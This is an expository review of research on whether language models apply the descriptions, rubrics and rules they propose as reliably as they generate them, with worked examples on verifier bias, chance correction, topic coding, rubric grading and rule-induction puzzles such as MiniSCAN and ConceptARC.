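# Whether language models generate descriptions more reliably than they can apply them

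## The question, and the ways of measuring it

People use large language models both to describe things and to judge them. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, showed GPT-3 samples of customer reviews of Air Canada and of its low-price subsidiary, and asked how the two groups differed. For the subsidiary, it produced the description "mentions lack of legroom". To apply that description, a model reads a single review, such as a complaint about five hours with both knees against the seat in front, and decides whether it fits. Almost any person who could write the description could do this correctly, but a language model may write a good description and still misjudge the reviews. The measured size of that gap depends a great deal on the test used.

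A model acts as a *generator* when someone asks it to produce an answer, a rule, a description or an example. The same model acts as a *validator* when someone asks it whether a given answer is correct or a given item fits a description. A *proposed property* is a rule, definition or description that the model itself has stated, such as the one about legroom. (The airline study used a different model, Flan-T5, as its validator, so it illustrates the procedure without testing a model against itself.)

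*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats a proposed property as a function. For example, "is sports-related" returns 1 for the text "I love soccer." and 0 for a text about something else. A language model, acting as the validator, computes these values. In such a system a description affects the results only through those values, so a validator that misjudges texts changes which texts the description picks out, even though its wording stays the same.

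### Two requests, two runs

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, either the most likely or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces both a summary of a thousand reviews and a one-word "Yes" in this way.

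An experimenter can get a yes/no judgement by reading the answer the model writes, or by looking at the token probabilities before the model picks one. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and their variants, does the same for "No", and takes the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no. A result above zero counts as a yes. If the yes tokens add up to 0.6 and the no tokens to 0.3, the ratio is 2, its logarithm is positive, and the verdict is always yes. If the answer were instead drawn at random from the same probabilities, about one verdict in three would be "No".

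The two readings can differ by much more than that. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared them on multiple-choice questions, where the first token ought to be the letter of an option. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the most likely letter differed from the model's written answer in 51% of cases on a test of general knowledge and in over 60% on opinion questions. Models tuned for conversation often open with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the first token then carries little information about the choice. These models are old, and the mismatch on the knowledge test fell to 13% for the largest model in the same family. Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer, so their first token doesn't indicate their choice and the experimenter has to read the final answer.

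Whichever reading the experimenter uses, the model makes the judgement in a fresh run, with nothing carried over from the first request except what the experimenter pastes into the second. The same network handles both requests, but the input and the kind of reply differ. The generator chooses among an enormous number of possible strings, while the validator chooses between two. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues give two examples from a small model, Gemma-2-2B. It made "fruit" the most likely next token after "Olives are a kind of", but answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. Conversely, it agreed that a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a comparatively low probability as the end of "A poodle is a kind of".

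Only the olive example is a real contradiction. Most people would finish the poodle sentence with "dog" without being inconsistent. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the general point with noble gases. Helium and oganesson are both correct examples, so a good validator should accept both, but no sensible generator would offer them equally often. A low probability of producing an answer may mean only that the answer is rare. The paper also states a deeper difficulty, that a language model has no single, internally consistent belief that both requests draw on.

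Some disagreement is also sampling noise. If a model answers "Yes" to a yes/no question 70% of the time, two runs of the same question will agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An experiment that samples one answer per request will count some of this noise as inconsistency.

### Three questions that look like one

The narrowest question is whether a model recognises its own answer as correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with a version of ChatGPT that added 7 and 8 correctly and then marked the answer false. The paper measures *generator-validator consistency*, the share of cases in which a model's judgement agrees with what it was asked to generate.

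Applying a property it has proposed to new items is a harder test for a model than applying it to its own examples, because the new items come from elsewhere and some will be awkward. A model might approve all its own examples of sarcasm, which are likely to be typical, but misjudge a dry remark in a real review. A model can also sort items without being given or stating a property. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave models lists of objects, such as a medium blue rectangle, with labels showing which were "wudsy", an invented adjective, and had the models label further objects. The hidden rule might be "blue or small, but not both". A model can do this well without stating the rule, so good labelling doesn't show whether the rule it would state is the one it follows. To find out, the experimenter also has to ask for the rule and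 check the labels against it.

Last, researchers can compare a model's description of itself with its behaviour. For example, a model might write that it never recommends a specific dose of a medicine, then recommend one in the next conversation. The model's own behaviour determines whether the description was true, so this test has no outside answer key. The description may also come from sources that have little to do with this particular model, such as the many texts about how AI assistants behave.

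Success on one of these measures is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, a model may reliably approve its own correct sums but sort reviews badly, or sort reviews well but be unable to predict which reviews it would write itself.

### Judging and producing

"Applying" a property covers two activities. Someone who has defined a haiku can apply the definition by *judging* whether a given poem is one, or by *producing* a poem that is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests both. After a model has defined a concept, it is asked to classify examples, to write an example under set constraints, and to edit an example so that it fits or stops fitting. The "potemkin rate" is the rate of failure on these tasks after a correct definition. In the paper's best-known case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but failed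 to produce one, filling a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

Writing an instance is "generating" in the everyday sense, but here it counts as applying whenever the model has to satisfy a property it has already stated. It is not obvious whether producing an instance or judging one should be easier. A model producing an instance has far more ways to go wrong, but it can choose a textbook example, whereas one judging an instance has to deal with whatever item it is given. A result from one kind of test can't be assumed to hold for the other without further evidence.

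### The validator that always says yes

The obvious way to measure whether a model agrees with its own answers is to count how often it approves them. Li and colleagues consider this measure but reject it, because a validator that replies "correct" to everything would score 100%. For arithmetic, they instead have the generator write a right answer and a wrong one, and they count a case as consistent only if the validator approves the answer meant to be right or rejects the one meant to be wrong. For tasks like making a sentence funnier, they show the validator the original and the rewrite as options A and B, in random order, and it has to pick the rewrite. A validator that always approves, or always answers "A", then scores 50%.

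The naive count also makes mildly biased validators look better than they are. If a validator approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and the generator's answers are all right, the naive count gives a consistency of 90%. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the same validator is correct 65% of the time.

The bias can also run towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, took questions about legal texts that offered two named options and rephrased them as yes/no questions. In English, all five models he tested moved towards "no". GPT-4o chose the second option for 37% of the items in the neutral wording and answered "no" for 63% in the yes/no wording. For four of the five models, the shift towards "no" persisted when the question was "Do you disagree…?", where "no" means the opposite. The finding is limited to English legal material and one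 prompt per condition, and no clear pattern appeared in German or Polish. Still, a validator with this bias would reject many of its own good answers, and the naive count would record a deep inconsistency that was mostly a preference for the word "no".

Adding wrong answers creates another problem, because implausible ones make the test easier. In one of Li and colleagues' sample prompts, the problem is 89541 − 9374 and the wrong answer is 98815. A validator could reject that answer without doing the subtraction, because it is larger than 89541.

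### Scores with different chance levels

Suppose a model answers 70% of open questions correctly, and gives the right verdict on 80% of yes/no questions, half of which have "yes" as the true answer. It looks like a better validator than generator. But a coin gets 50% on the yes/no questions, while blind guessing on most open questions gets close to nothing. *Chance correction* rescales a score so that guessing counts as zero ability:

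corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the yes/no questions this gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The open questions stay at about 0.70, which is now the higher score. For example, a validator that can answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses at random on the other 40 gets 20 of those right by luck, and 80 in all. Mancoridis and colleagues apply the same correction to errors by doubling the error rate on two-way questions, so that 20% wrong becomes 0.4 and a score of 1 means guessing.

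The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, but real models also make systematic mistakes, as with the olives. It also doesn't account for clues in the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put five-option questions about same-day BBC stories to six commercial chatbots, and the best scored above 90%. Without the options, on one day's questions, the best systems lost 11–13%, and the six together lost 16–17% on average. Lucky guesses explain little of this drop, because with five options the correction lowers a score of 90% only to 87.5%. The rest presumably comes from the help that options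 give, or from stricter marking of free answers.

So a raw comparison of open answers with yes/no verdicts favours the validator, and a corrected one probably still favours it somewhat.

### Whose mistake it was

When a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection is wrong. Li and colleagues make this point about their humour task, where the rewrite may not have been funnier, or the validator may not have recognised that it was. The rate of disagreement doesn't show how much of it comes from each kind of error. The table illustrates this with three invented models, assuming that each validator is equally accurate on right and wrong answers.

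| Answers that are right | Verdicts that are right | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% | 32% |
| 95% | 70% | 28.5% | 3.5% | 32% |
| 70% | 95% | 3.5% | 28.5% | 32% |

The model in the second row is excellent at generating but poor at validating, and the model in the third row is the reverse. The 32% is the same for both models, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart.

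Agreement doesn't reliably indicate correctness either. In the first row, the validator approves a wrong answer in a further 4% of cases, which count as consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues treat self-disagreement as a lower bound on a model's misunderstandings, because each rejection reveals an error somewhere but the measure misses errors that the model makes twice.

Deciding whether an error lies in the description or in the model's application of it requires a standard from outside the model, such as expert labels, a program that computes the right answer, or human readers. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues used human readers to check the legroom description. They measured, roughly, the share of the subsidiary's reviews that fit the description minus the share of the parent airline's. The difference was 0.38 by the validator model's judgments and 0.16 by those of paid raters, who worked on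 a sample from a separate half of the reviews. The description was right about the direction of the difference, but the validator seems to have overestimated its size. Some of the gap between the two figures may come from the different samples.

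## Describing a set of texts, then sorting the texts by that description

The legroom description came from a system in which one model proposes how two collections of texts differ, and a second model checks each proposal against individual texts. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built an earlier version in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so their *proposer* received only five texts from each collection. A difference found in such a small sample may not hold across the collections, so the second model, the *verifier*, tested each guess on many more texts. The verifier does a validator's job but, as in the airline study, it is a different model from the generator.

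### How the proposer and the verifier work

The proposer's prompt lists the ten texts in their two groups and ends with an unfinished sentence comparing group 1 with group 0. GPT-3 completes the sentence, for example with "is more positive". Thirty such prompts, with two completions each, give 60 candidate descriptions.

The verifier reads one text from each collection and answers a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It then answers again with the two texts swapped. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the score for the pair is

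score = (answer with the group 1 text as A − answer with the group 0 text as A + 1) / 2

A yes followed by a no scores 1, a no followed by a yes scores 0, and the same answer twice scores 0.5. The average over 400 random pairs estimates how often the description would pick out the text from group 1. The system outputs the five descriptions with the highest averages.

Neither model had been trained for this task, so the researchers made training data. They used GPT-3 to help write 302 descriptions, such as "loves school" and "is written in first person". GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit them, and three crowd workers voted on whether each text fitted its description. The proposer was trained to produce a description from five texts that fitted it and five that did not. The verifier was trained to pick which of two texts fitted a description better, using 30 pairs per description.

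The test used 54 datasets, each dividing texts into two classes, such as spam and ordinary messages. People had already described one class in each dataset. The researchers compared each system's five descriptions with the human ones, without knowing which system had produced them. The table gives sizes in parameters, the adjustable values inside a network.

| System | Same meaning as the human description | Close to it | Total out of 54 |
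|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained proposer (13 billion), no verifier | 4 | 0 | 4 (7%) |
| Untrained proposer (13 billion), with verifier | 11 | 6 | 17 (31%) |
| Trained proposer (13 billion), with verifier | 22 | 11 | 33 (61%) |
| Trained proposer (175 billion), with verifier | 31 | 10 | 41 (76%) |

Adding verification raised the total from 4 to 17, and then training the proposer raised it to 33. The researchers did not test a trained proposer without a verifier, so the verifier's contribution to the better systems is unknown.

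The verifier separated the two classes far from perfectly, even when it received the human description. In the spam dataset, the system correctly proposed that spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks", although the verifier was worse at spotting a hyperlink than a simple rule would be. The researchers credit the correct proposal mainly to the proposer, which was 16 times larger than the verifier.

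The 2023 system of Zhong, Zhang and colleagues differs in that the user states a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs, and each description must be true or false of a single text. The researchers also trained the verifier, Flan-T5, on crowd workers' ratings of 3,138 description-text pairs. The system drops a description if the measured difference between the collections could easily be chance.

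The accuracy test used 300 artificial problems with known answers. In one problem, the first collection might be English texts about sports and the second French texts about art, and the goal would be to find the difference in topic. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system named the right difference in 27% of problems when it output the proposal the verifier ranked highest, and in 8% when it output a proposal at random. The figures were 53% and 24% when near misses counted as correct. Using the verifier therefore made the system much more accurate, even though the verifier was unreliable.

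### What an unreliable verifier does to the result

Suppose that a share p of a collection really fits a description. The verifier accepts a share s of the texts that fit (its *sensitivity*) and rejects a share c of the texts that don't (its *specificity*). The share of the whole collection that it accepts is then

measured share = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

The first term is the correct acceptances and the second is the false ones. For two collections with true shares p₁ and p₀, subtracting one measured share from the other gives

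measured difference = (s + c − 1)(p₁ − p₀)

If the true shares are 60% and 20%, and s and c are both 0.8, the verifier accepts 56% of the first collection and 32% of the second. It measures a difference of 24 points when the true difference is 40. A verifier that accepts everything has s = 1 and c = 0, and measures no difference at all. As long as s + c is more than 1, the verifier correctly shows which collection has the larger share.

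The shrinkage still makes differences harder to detect. With a factor of 0.6, a researcher needs nearly three times as many texts to be equally sure that a difference is real, because the sampling noise stays about the same size. The system may also pick the wrong description. For example, a description with a true difference of 40 points scores 24 if the verifier applies it with s = c = 0.8, which is lower than the 27 scored by a description with a true difference of 30 points that is easier to check, with s = c = 0.95. A researcher who has estimated s and c from hand-labelled texts can correct for this by dividing each measured difference by that description's s + c − 1.

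Zhong, Zhang and colleagues report 13 descriptions that crowd workers also checked, including the one about legroom. The verifier's figure was higher than the workers' for all 13, averaging 0.29 compared with 0.12, although according to this formula a verifier never exaggerates a difference.

The most likely explanation is that the formula assumes the same s and c in both collections. Suppose that 10% of each airline's reviews mention legroom and the verifier correctly accepts 80% of those. It also wrongly accepts 30% of the low-price airline's other reviews, because many complain about the seats in some way, but it wrongly accepts only 5% of the parent airline's. In total, it accepts 35% of the low-price airline's reviews and 12.5% of the parent airline's, a gap of 22.5 points, even though both sets mention legroom equally often. The instructions to the crowd workers warned against this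 kind of error with the example that "Really love the flight!!" does not mention a good breakfast, even though people who enjoyed breakfast tend to love the flight.

Selection probably adds to the exaggeration, since the system keeps descriptions that its verifier scores highly, including some whose scores are too high. The workers' figures may also be a little low, because the workers gave graded answers and any hesitation pulls a text's average towards one half.

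Training on a verifier's scores can widen the gap between those scores and human ratings. In a small experiment in the same paper, Flan-T5 proposed eight descriptions for each small group of texts, scored them itself and then trained on the one it scored highest. Its average score for its proposals rose from 0.22 to 0.37, while the crowd workers' average rose only from 0.07 to 0.10.

### Topic labels and codebooks

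Social scientists have long done both steps by hand. They read a sample of texts, write a *codebook*, which is a list of categories with definitions, and then use it to label every text. *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (2023) extended the automated version from two collections to many groups, each with a written explanation.

*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 read about 1,000 documents one at a time and either file each under an existing topic or add a new one. GPT-3.5 then used the finished list to assign a topic to each of several thousand other documents. The researchers compared the resulting groups with human categories, on a scale where random grouping scores close to 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The system scored 0.74 on Wikipedia articles and 0.57 on summaries of bills in the US Congress. An older method based on word counts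 scored 0.64 and 0.52.

They also tried weaker models in each role. When Mistral-7B, a small open model, did the assigning, the score on the bills fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. But it was useless as a proposer because it produced 1,418 topics, most of them far too specific. GPT-3.5 produced 151, and GPT-4's standard lists had 31 and 79. The weaker models struggled partly because they did not follow the long instructions for proposing topics, which is less of a problem for current models.

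These scores measure describing and sorting together, because the people who made the human categories never saw the model's list. All five mismatches that Pham and colleagues examined involved documents that could reasonably go under more than one topic. Measuring sorting alone requires people to sort the texts using the same labels as the model.

*Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) comes close to this. Two specialists looked at 500 posts from X and 500 from Bluesky and judged whether the theme a model had assigned to each post was adequate. They judged it adequate for about 90% of the Bluesky posts. However, this design can't detect posts that belonged to a theme but were placed elsewhere, and people may accept a label they would not have chosen.

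In *ProxAnn*, Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025) gave people and models the same task. Each read seven documents and 15 keywords from a group, wrote a label for the group, and rated from 1 to 5 how well seven more documents fitted that label. The study covered 48 groups, with at least four people recruited for each. On Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o mini had a 56% chance of matching the other people's ratings at least as well as a randomly chosen person did, and on legislative bills it had a 65% chance. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the chances were 22% and 30%.

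The human ratings are a low standard for comparison on the bills, though. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between participants was only 0.31 to 0.37, compared with 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia. Each participant also rated documents by their own label, so participants may have disagreed because their labels differed or because they rated differently.

Capable models now apply codebooks written by people about as consistently as people do. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the three authors and 13 models used the original codebooks from several published studies to code the same 100 texts from each study. The better models agreed with the authors about as well as the authors agreed with one another.

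*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) is an example from ordinary research use. Researchers wrote 29 codes for chatbots that teachers had built and the conversations people had with them, and a model applied the codes to 17,407 messages. One person checked a tenth of the model's labels, with extra cases of rare and unstable codes. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.71 for the codes that describe messages and between 0.80 and 0.89 for the other three sets of codes.

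*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds high agreement for codebooks with a few categories, but widely varying results for those with 10 to 30 codes. Trained people also struggle with complex codebooks.

Models also still trail people at judging some long texts. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), people and models judged whether long research reports met each of a set of criteria. The models' agreement with people ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 on a scale up to 1, at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement between people. When the graders could also answer "partly", agreement fell by about 20 points.

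Models do less well at writing the categories. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025) compared automatic systems like TopicGPT with one in which a person supervises how topics are created. The supervised system sorted documents best overall, and the person had to label only about 50 of them. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), experts rated codes proposed by models and people for single sentences, and preferred the models' codes for easy sentences and the people's codes for complex ones.

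### Grading by self-written criteria

Developers also use the two steps to grade answers. In the version that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, a model reads a user's request and writes a *rubric*, a list of four to seven yes/no questions that a good answer should satisfy. The same model then sees two answers and picks the one that does better on the rubric. The model is both generator and validator, and each question is a proposed property.

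*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated writing a rubric from applying it by changing only the source of the rubric. It used 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Each model judged the pairs with no rubric, with its own rubric, and with one that human experts had written from the request alone. Gemini-3-Flash chose the better answer in 56.4% of pairs with no rubric, 58.0% with its own and 85.3% with the experts'. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, these scores are about 0.13, 0.16 and 0.71. For all seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage points higher with the human rubrics than with the model's own.

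The models' rubrics often missed what people cared about. Across five methods of generating rubrics, they covered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of their own criteria matched no human criterion. In one case, a user asked for code to convert every possible SQL query (a request to one type of database) into the format of another type. The human rubric required the answer to say that this is unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries and completeness, so the model, applying it faithfully, rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case.

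Writing more criteria did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria per request.

The choice of material partly explains the size of the gap. Zhang and colleagues kept pairs that tend to mislead models, for example because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. The models' own rubrics would presumably do better on easier pairs. A senior reviewer also polished the human rubrics, and the team checked some of them against other answers.

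Even so, the evidence suggests that capable models are worse at proposing descriptions than at applying them, at least when judged by what people would have wanted. Other studies of rubrics mostly support this. Dhole's *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models' rubrics matched human ones poorly, and that showing models the rubrics for similar requests helped. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% to 42.9%.

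*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) provides a counterexample. It compared rubrics for long research questions head to head. Ordinary model-written rubrics won 40% of their comparisons, and human-written ones won 28%. An automatic method that collected points from several reports and merged them won 70%. A good rubric for such questions has to cover a lot of material, and a person writing from memory may leave much of it out.

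Models also make mistakes when they apply good criteria. In *RubricBench*, the best accuracy with human rubrics was about 85%. Some of the remaining 15% reflects debatable human choices, but some comes from models misapplying the rubrics. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge model wrote that answer B did not provide one, then chose B for its better explanation.

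A criterion is easier to apply when its author has already done more of the work. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system in which a frontier model turns an exam into a rubric once and cheaper models use it to grade. Small models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of grader accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less with each other. Nearly all the rubric's benefit came from the official answer it contained.

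That study measured agreement among models, not with people, but it fits a result in *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026), where models wrote their own criteria and scored texts by them. The models generally did this consistently, but less reliably when the task required factual knowledge. A model can easily write "the answer is factually accurate" as a criterion, but it must know the facts to apply it.

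## Inferring a rule from examples, then carrying it out

Puzzles with exact answers make it easier to tell whether a mistake lies in the rule a model has stated or in how the model applies it. If the rule is to remove the first number and the last two from a list, a program can work out the correct result, whereas two people can disagree about whether a review mentions legroom. The claim that models can't apply the rules they propose comes largely from experiments with such puzzles. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) concluded that GPT-4 was excellent at proposing rules but poor at carrying them out.

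### How the system finds a rule

In each task, GPT-4 sees a few inputs with their outputs and has to state the rule that turns one into the other. The system works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 proposes five rules.
2. A program applies each rule to the examples, and the system keeps the rule that gets the most of them right.
3. If that rule still fails on some examples, GPT-4 sees those examples again, with the right output and the output its rule gave, and proposes five new rules.

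The loop stops when a rule fits every example, or after three rounds. Suppose the hidden rule is to pick the first item of a list. If the first item is also the smallest in the first two examples, "pick the smallest item" fits them equally well. A third example, where the first item is not the smallest, shows that this rule is wrong. GPT-4 tended to repair a failed rule by adding an exception, so it rarely recovered when its first idea was entirely wrong.

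An *interpreter* is whatever carries out a stated rule on an input, either a program or the language model itself. It receives the rule and a new input but not the original examples, so a vague rule will usually fail. Qiu and colleagues used four sets of puzzles:

| Puzzles | What GPT-4 has to find | Example | Examples shown per task | Test items per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE (100 tasks) | Which objects switch on a light | If a blue rubber sphere switches it on, so does any group that includes one | 6 | 4 |
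| MiniSCAN (100 tasks) | What invented words mean | "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" means "three times", so "siun mcneilt" gives BLUE BLUE BLUE | 14 | 10 |
| List Functions (250 tasks) | What happens to a list of numbers | Removing the first number and the last two turns 9, 7, 1, 8, 2, 3 into 7, 1, 8 | 8 | 8 |
| MiniARC (130 tasks) | How a 5 × 5 grid of colours changes | A square outline disappears and its empty inside fills with a new colour | 3 | 3 |

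For ACRE and MiniSCAN, GPT-4 had to write its rules in a fixed format that a program could read. For the other two, it wrote them in English, then translated them into Python code, which a computer ran.

The study reports *raw accuracy*, the share of test items answered correctly, averaged over tasks, and *task accuracy*, the share of tasks in which every test item is answered correctly. Qiu and colleagues regard task accuracy as the better measure of whether a model has found the rule, because a model that gets only some items right may be relying on something else.

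### GPT-4 compared with a program

The researchers took the final rules from the loop and had GPT-4 apply them to the test items, instead of the program.

| Puzzles | Raw accuracy, program | Raw accuracy, GPT-4 | Task accuracy, program | Task accuracy, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 82.5% | 77.8% | 59% | 47% |
| MiniSCAN | 93.3% | 67.6% | 85% | 0% |
| List Functions | 71.2% | 65.8% | 61.2% | 50% |
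| MiniARC | 18.7% | 10.8% | 14.6% | 5.4% |

The program did better on all four sets and by both measures. It also did better than three other models applying their own rules, except with LLaMA2-70B on MiniSCAN, where both scored zero because the model's rules did not work at all. On MiniSCAN, Claude 2's rules gave the right answer for 41.2% of items when the program ran them and for 4.0% when Claude 2 applied them. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 29.3% and 3.0%. On ACRE and List Functions, the raw gaps for all three models were only 2 to 7 points.

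Qiu and colleagues also tried two standard ways to improve how GPT-4 applied the rules. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt left raw accuracy on MiniSCAN at 65.5%, and taking a majority vote over five answers left it at 67.5%. With either method, GPT-4 never got every answer right on a MiniSCAN task. On ACRE, step-by-step reasoning cut task accuracy from 47% to 25%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have truly understood its own rules, in which case asking it to reason about them wouldn't help.

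### Why MiniSCAN fell to zero

The fall from 85% to 0% on MiniSCAN is the most striking result in the study, but it mostly follows from the number of test items. Suppose that GPT-4 has a 67.6% chance of getting each item right, and that its mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of getting all ten right is then

0.676¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about two tasks in the 100. Even a score of exactly zero would come up about 13% of the time.

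A program's mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks instead, because it applies a rule the same way every time. If the rule is right, the program gets all ten items right, and if it is wrong, the program usually misses several. If mistakes were independent, a raw accuracy of 93.3% would give perfect scores on only half of the tasks, but the program got perfect scores on 85%. Task accuracy therefore greatly exaggerates the difference between a program and a worker that makes occasional random mistakes.

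GPT-4's mistakes were probably not independent either. All 100 MiniSCAN tasks reuse the same set of examples with new invented words. If GPT-4 always fails on the same two or three commands, it will fail at least one item in every task and score zero. Taking a majority vote over five answers had no effect, which supports this explanation. If each answer had been an independent draw with a 67.6% chance of being right, voting would have raised accuracy to about 80%.

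The fact that GPT-4 completed zero tasks perfectly adds little to the raw score, since it also completed none perfectly when it answered MiniSCAN items directly, without a stated rule, and got 61.7% of them right. The raw gap of 26 points is still large, and it is the finding that needs explaining.

GPT-4's results on List Functions are more favourable. Its raw accuracy was 65.8%, and it got all eight test items right on 50% of tasks. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have done so on only about 3.5%. The mistakes were concentrated in certain tasks, as they would be if GPT-4 followed most rules reliably but some of the rules were wrong.

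The program had perfect scores on 61.2% of the tasks, so those rules worked. If GPT-4's perfect scores were all on those same tasks, it carried out about 82% of the working rules without a mistake on any of the eight lists, which gives a rough estimate of 97.5% accuracy per list. The true figure is lower if GPT-4 also solved some tasks on which the program failed, for example because of a bad translation into Python.

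### Other limits of the comparison

Only ACRE resembles a yes/no judgement, because the answer is that the light is on, off or undetermined. The other three sets require the model to produce a whole list, sequence or grid, and one wrong element makes the answer wrong. ACRE also has the smallest raw gap, at 4.7 points, but lucky guesses understate it. If guessing gets half of the items right, correcting for chance doubles the gap to 9.4 points. The study is mainly evidence about producing what a rule requires, and weak evidence about judging whether an item fits a description.

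GPT-4 also had much more help proposing rules than applying them. It could propose up to 15 rules for each task, and a program checked each one and reported its failures, but GPT-4 received no such feedback when it applied the rules. When it was limited to one proposed rule with no second try, raw accuracy with the program was 77.0% on MiniSCAN and 51.6% on List Functions, compared with 93.3% and 71.2% for the full loop. GPT-4's success at proposing rules therefore depended partly on the program.

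The selection also favours the program, because the loop kept the rules that worked when the program ran them. It could keep an ambiguous English sentence because GPT-4 had happened to translate it into the right code, and GPT-4 might then read the same sentence differently when it applied the rule.

The translation step is also good evidence that GPT-4 understood its rules in at least one useful sense. On List Functions and MiniARC, GPT-4 itself turned the English rules into Python, and Qiu and colleagues found that the programs often represented the rules faithfully. GPT-4 was worse at working out a rule's result on a particular input without running code.

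On MiniARC, GPT-4 wrote poor rules. Its raw accuracy was highest, at 33.1%, when it did not state a rule at all. Its rules were often long and described changes cell by cell. In a puzzle resembling Tetris, one person wrote that the object drops and any full row disappears, while GPT-4 listed conditions for replacing individual 1s and 4s.

Qiu and colleagues say they don't expect a language model to match a program, but they argue that the gaps are too large to dismiss. They had people write rules for 50 of the List Functions puzzles and 50 of the MiniARC ones, but did not test whether people could apply their own rules to new items. The study therefore has no direct evidence that people would apply their rules much better than the models do.

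They do cite human results from similar studies. MiniSCAN comes from *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019), in which people learned seven invented words and responded to new instructions with rows of coloured circles. They averaged about 80%. If mistakes were independent, someone at that level would get ten out of ten only 11% of the time. On List Functions, people in an earlier study averaged 45.9%, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4 applying its own rules. These comparisons are loose because the procedures differed, but they don't suggest people are close to perfect.

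### Rules and grids from reasoning models

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The 2023 study had not tested any. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles built around 16 simple ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, then a new grid to change in the same way. The models had to give the rule and the changed grid in a single answer, and the researchers scored the two separately.

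Members of the research team sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the demonstrations. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This happened to work for every demonstration but gave the wrong result on the test grid.

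The table shows the results when the models could also write and run Python code. The last two columns are calculated from the study's published percentages.

| Model | Puzzles shown as | Right grid | Intended rule | Right grid when the rule was the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Numbers | 75.6% | 57% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Numbers | 60.4% | 46% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Numbers | 55.0% | 57% | 77% |
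| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14% | 28% |

When the puzzles were written as numbers, o3 and Gemini almost always produced the right grid if they had stated the intended rule. o3 mostly failed because it had the wrong rule. Of its wrong grids, 9% came with the intended rule, 52% with a rule that fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, and 36% with a rule that did not fit them. Claude carried out good rules less reliably, although part of its shortfall was formatting. Its score rises from 55.0% to 59.2% if right grids in the wrong format count.

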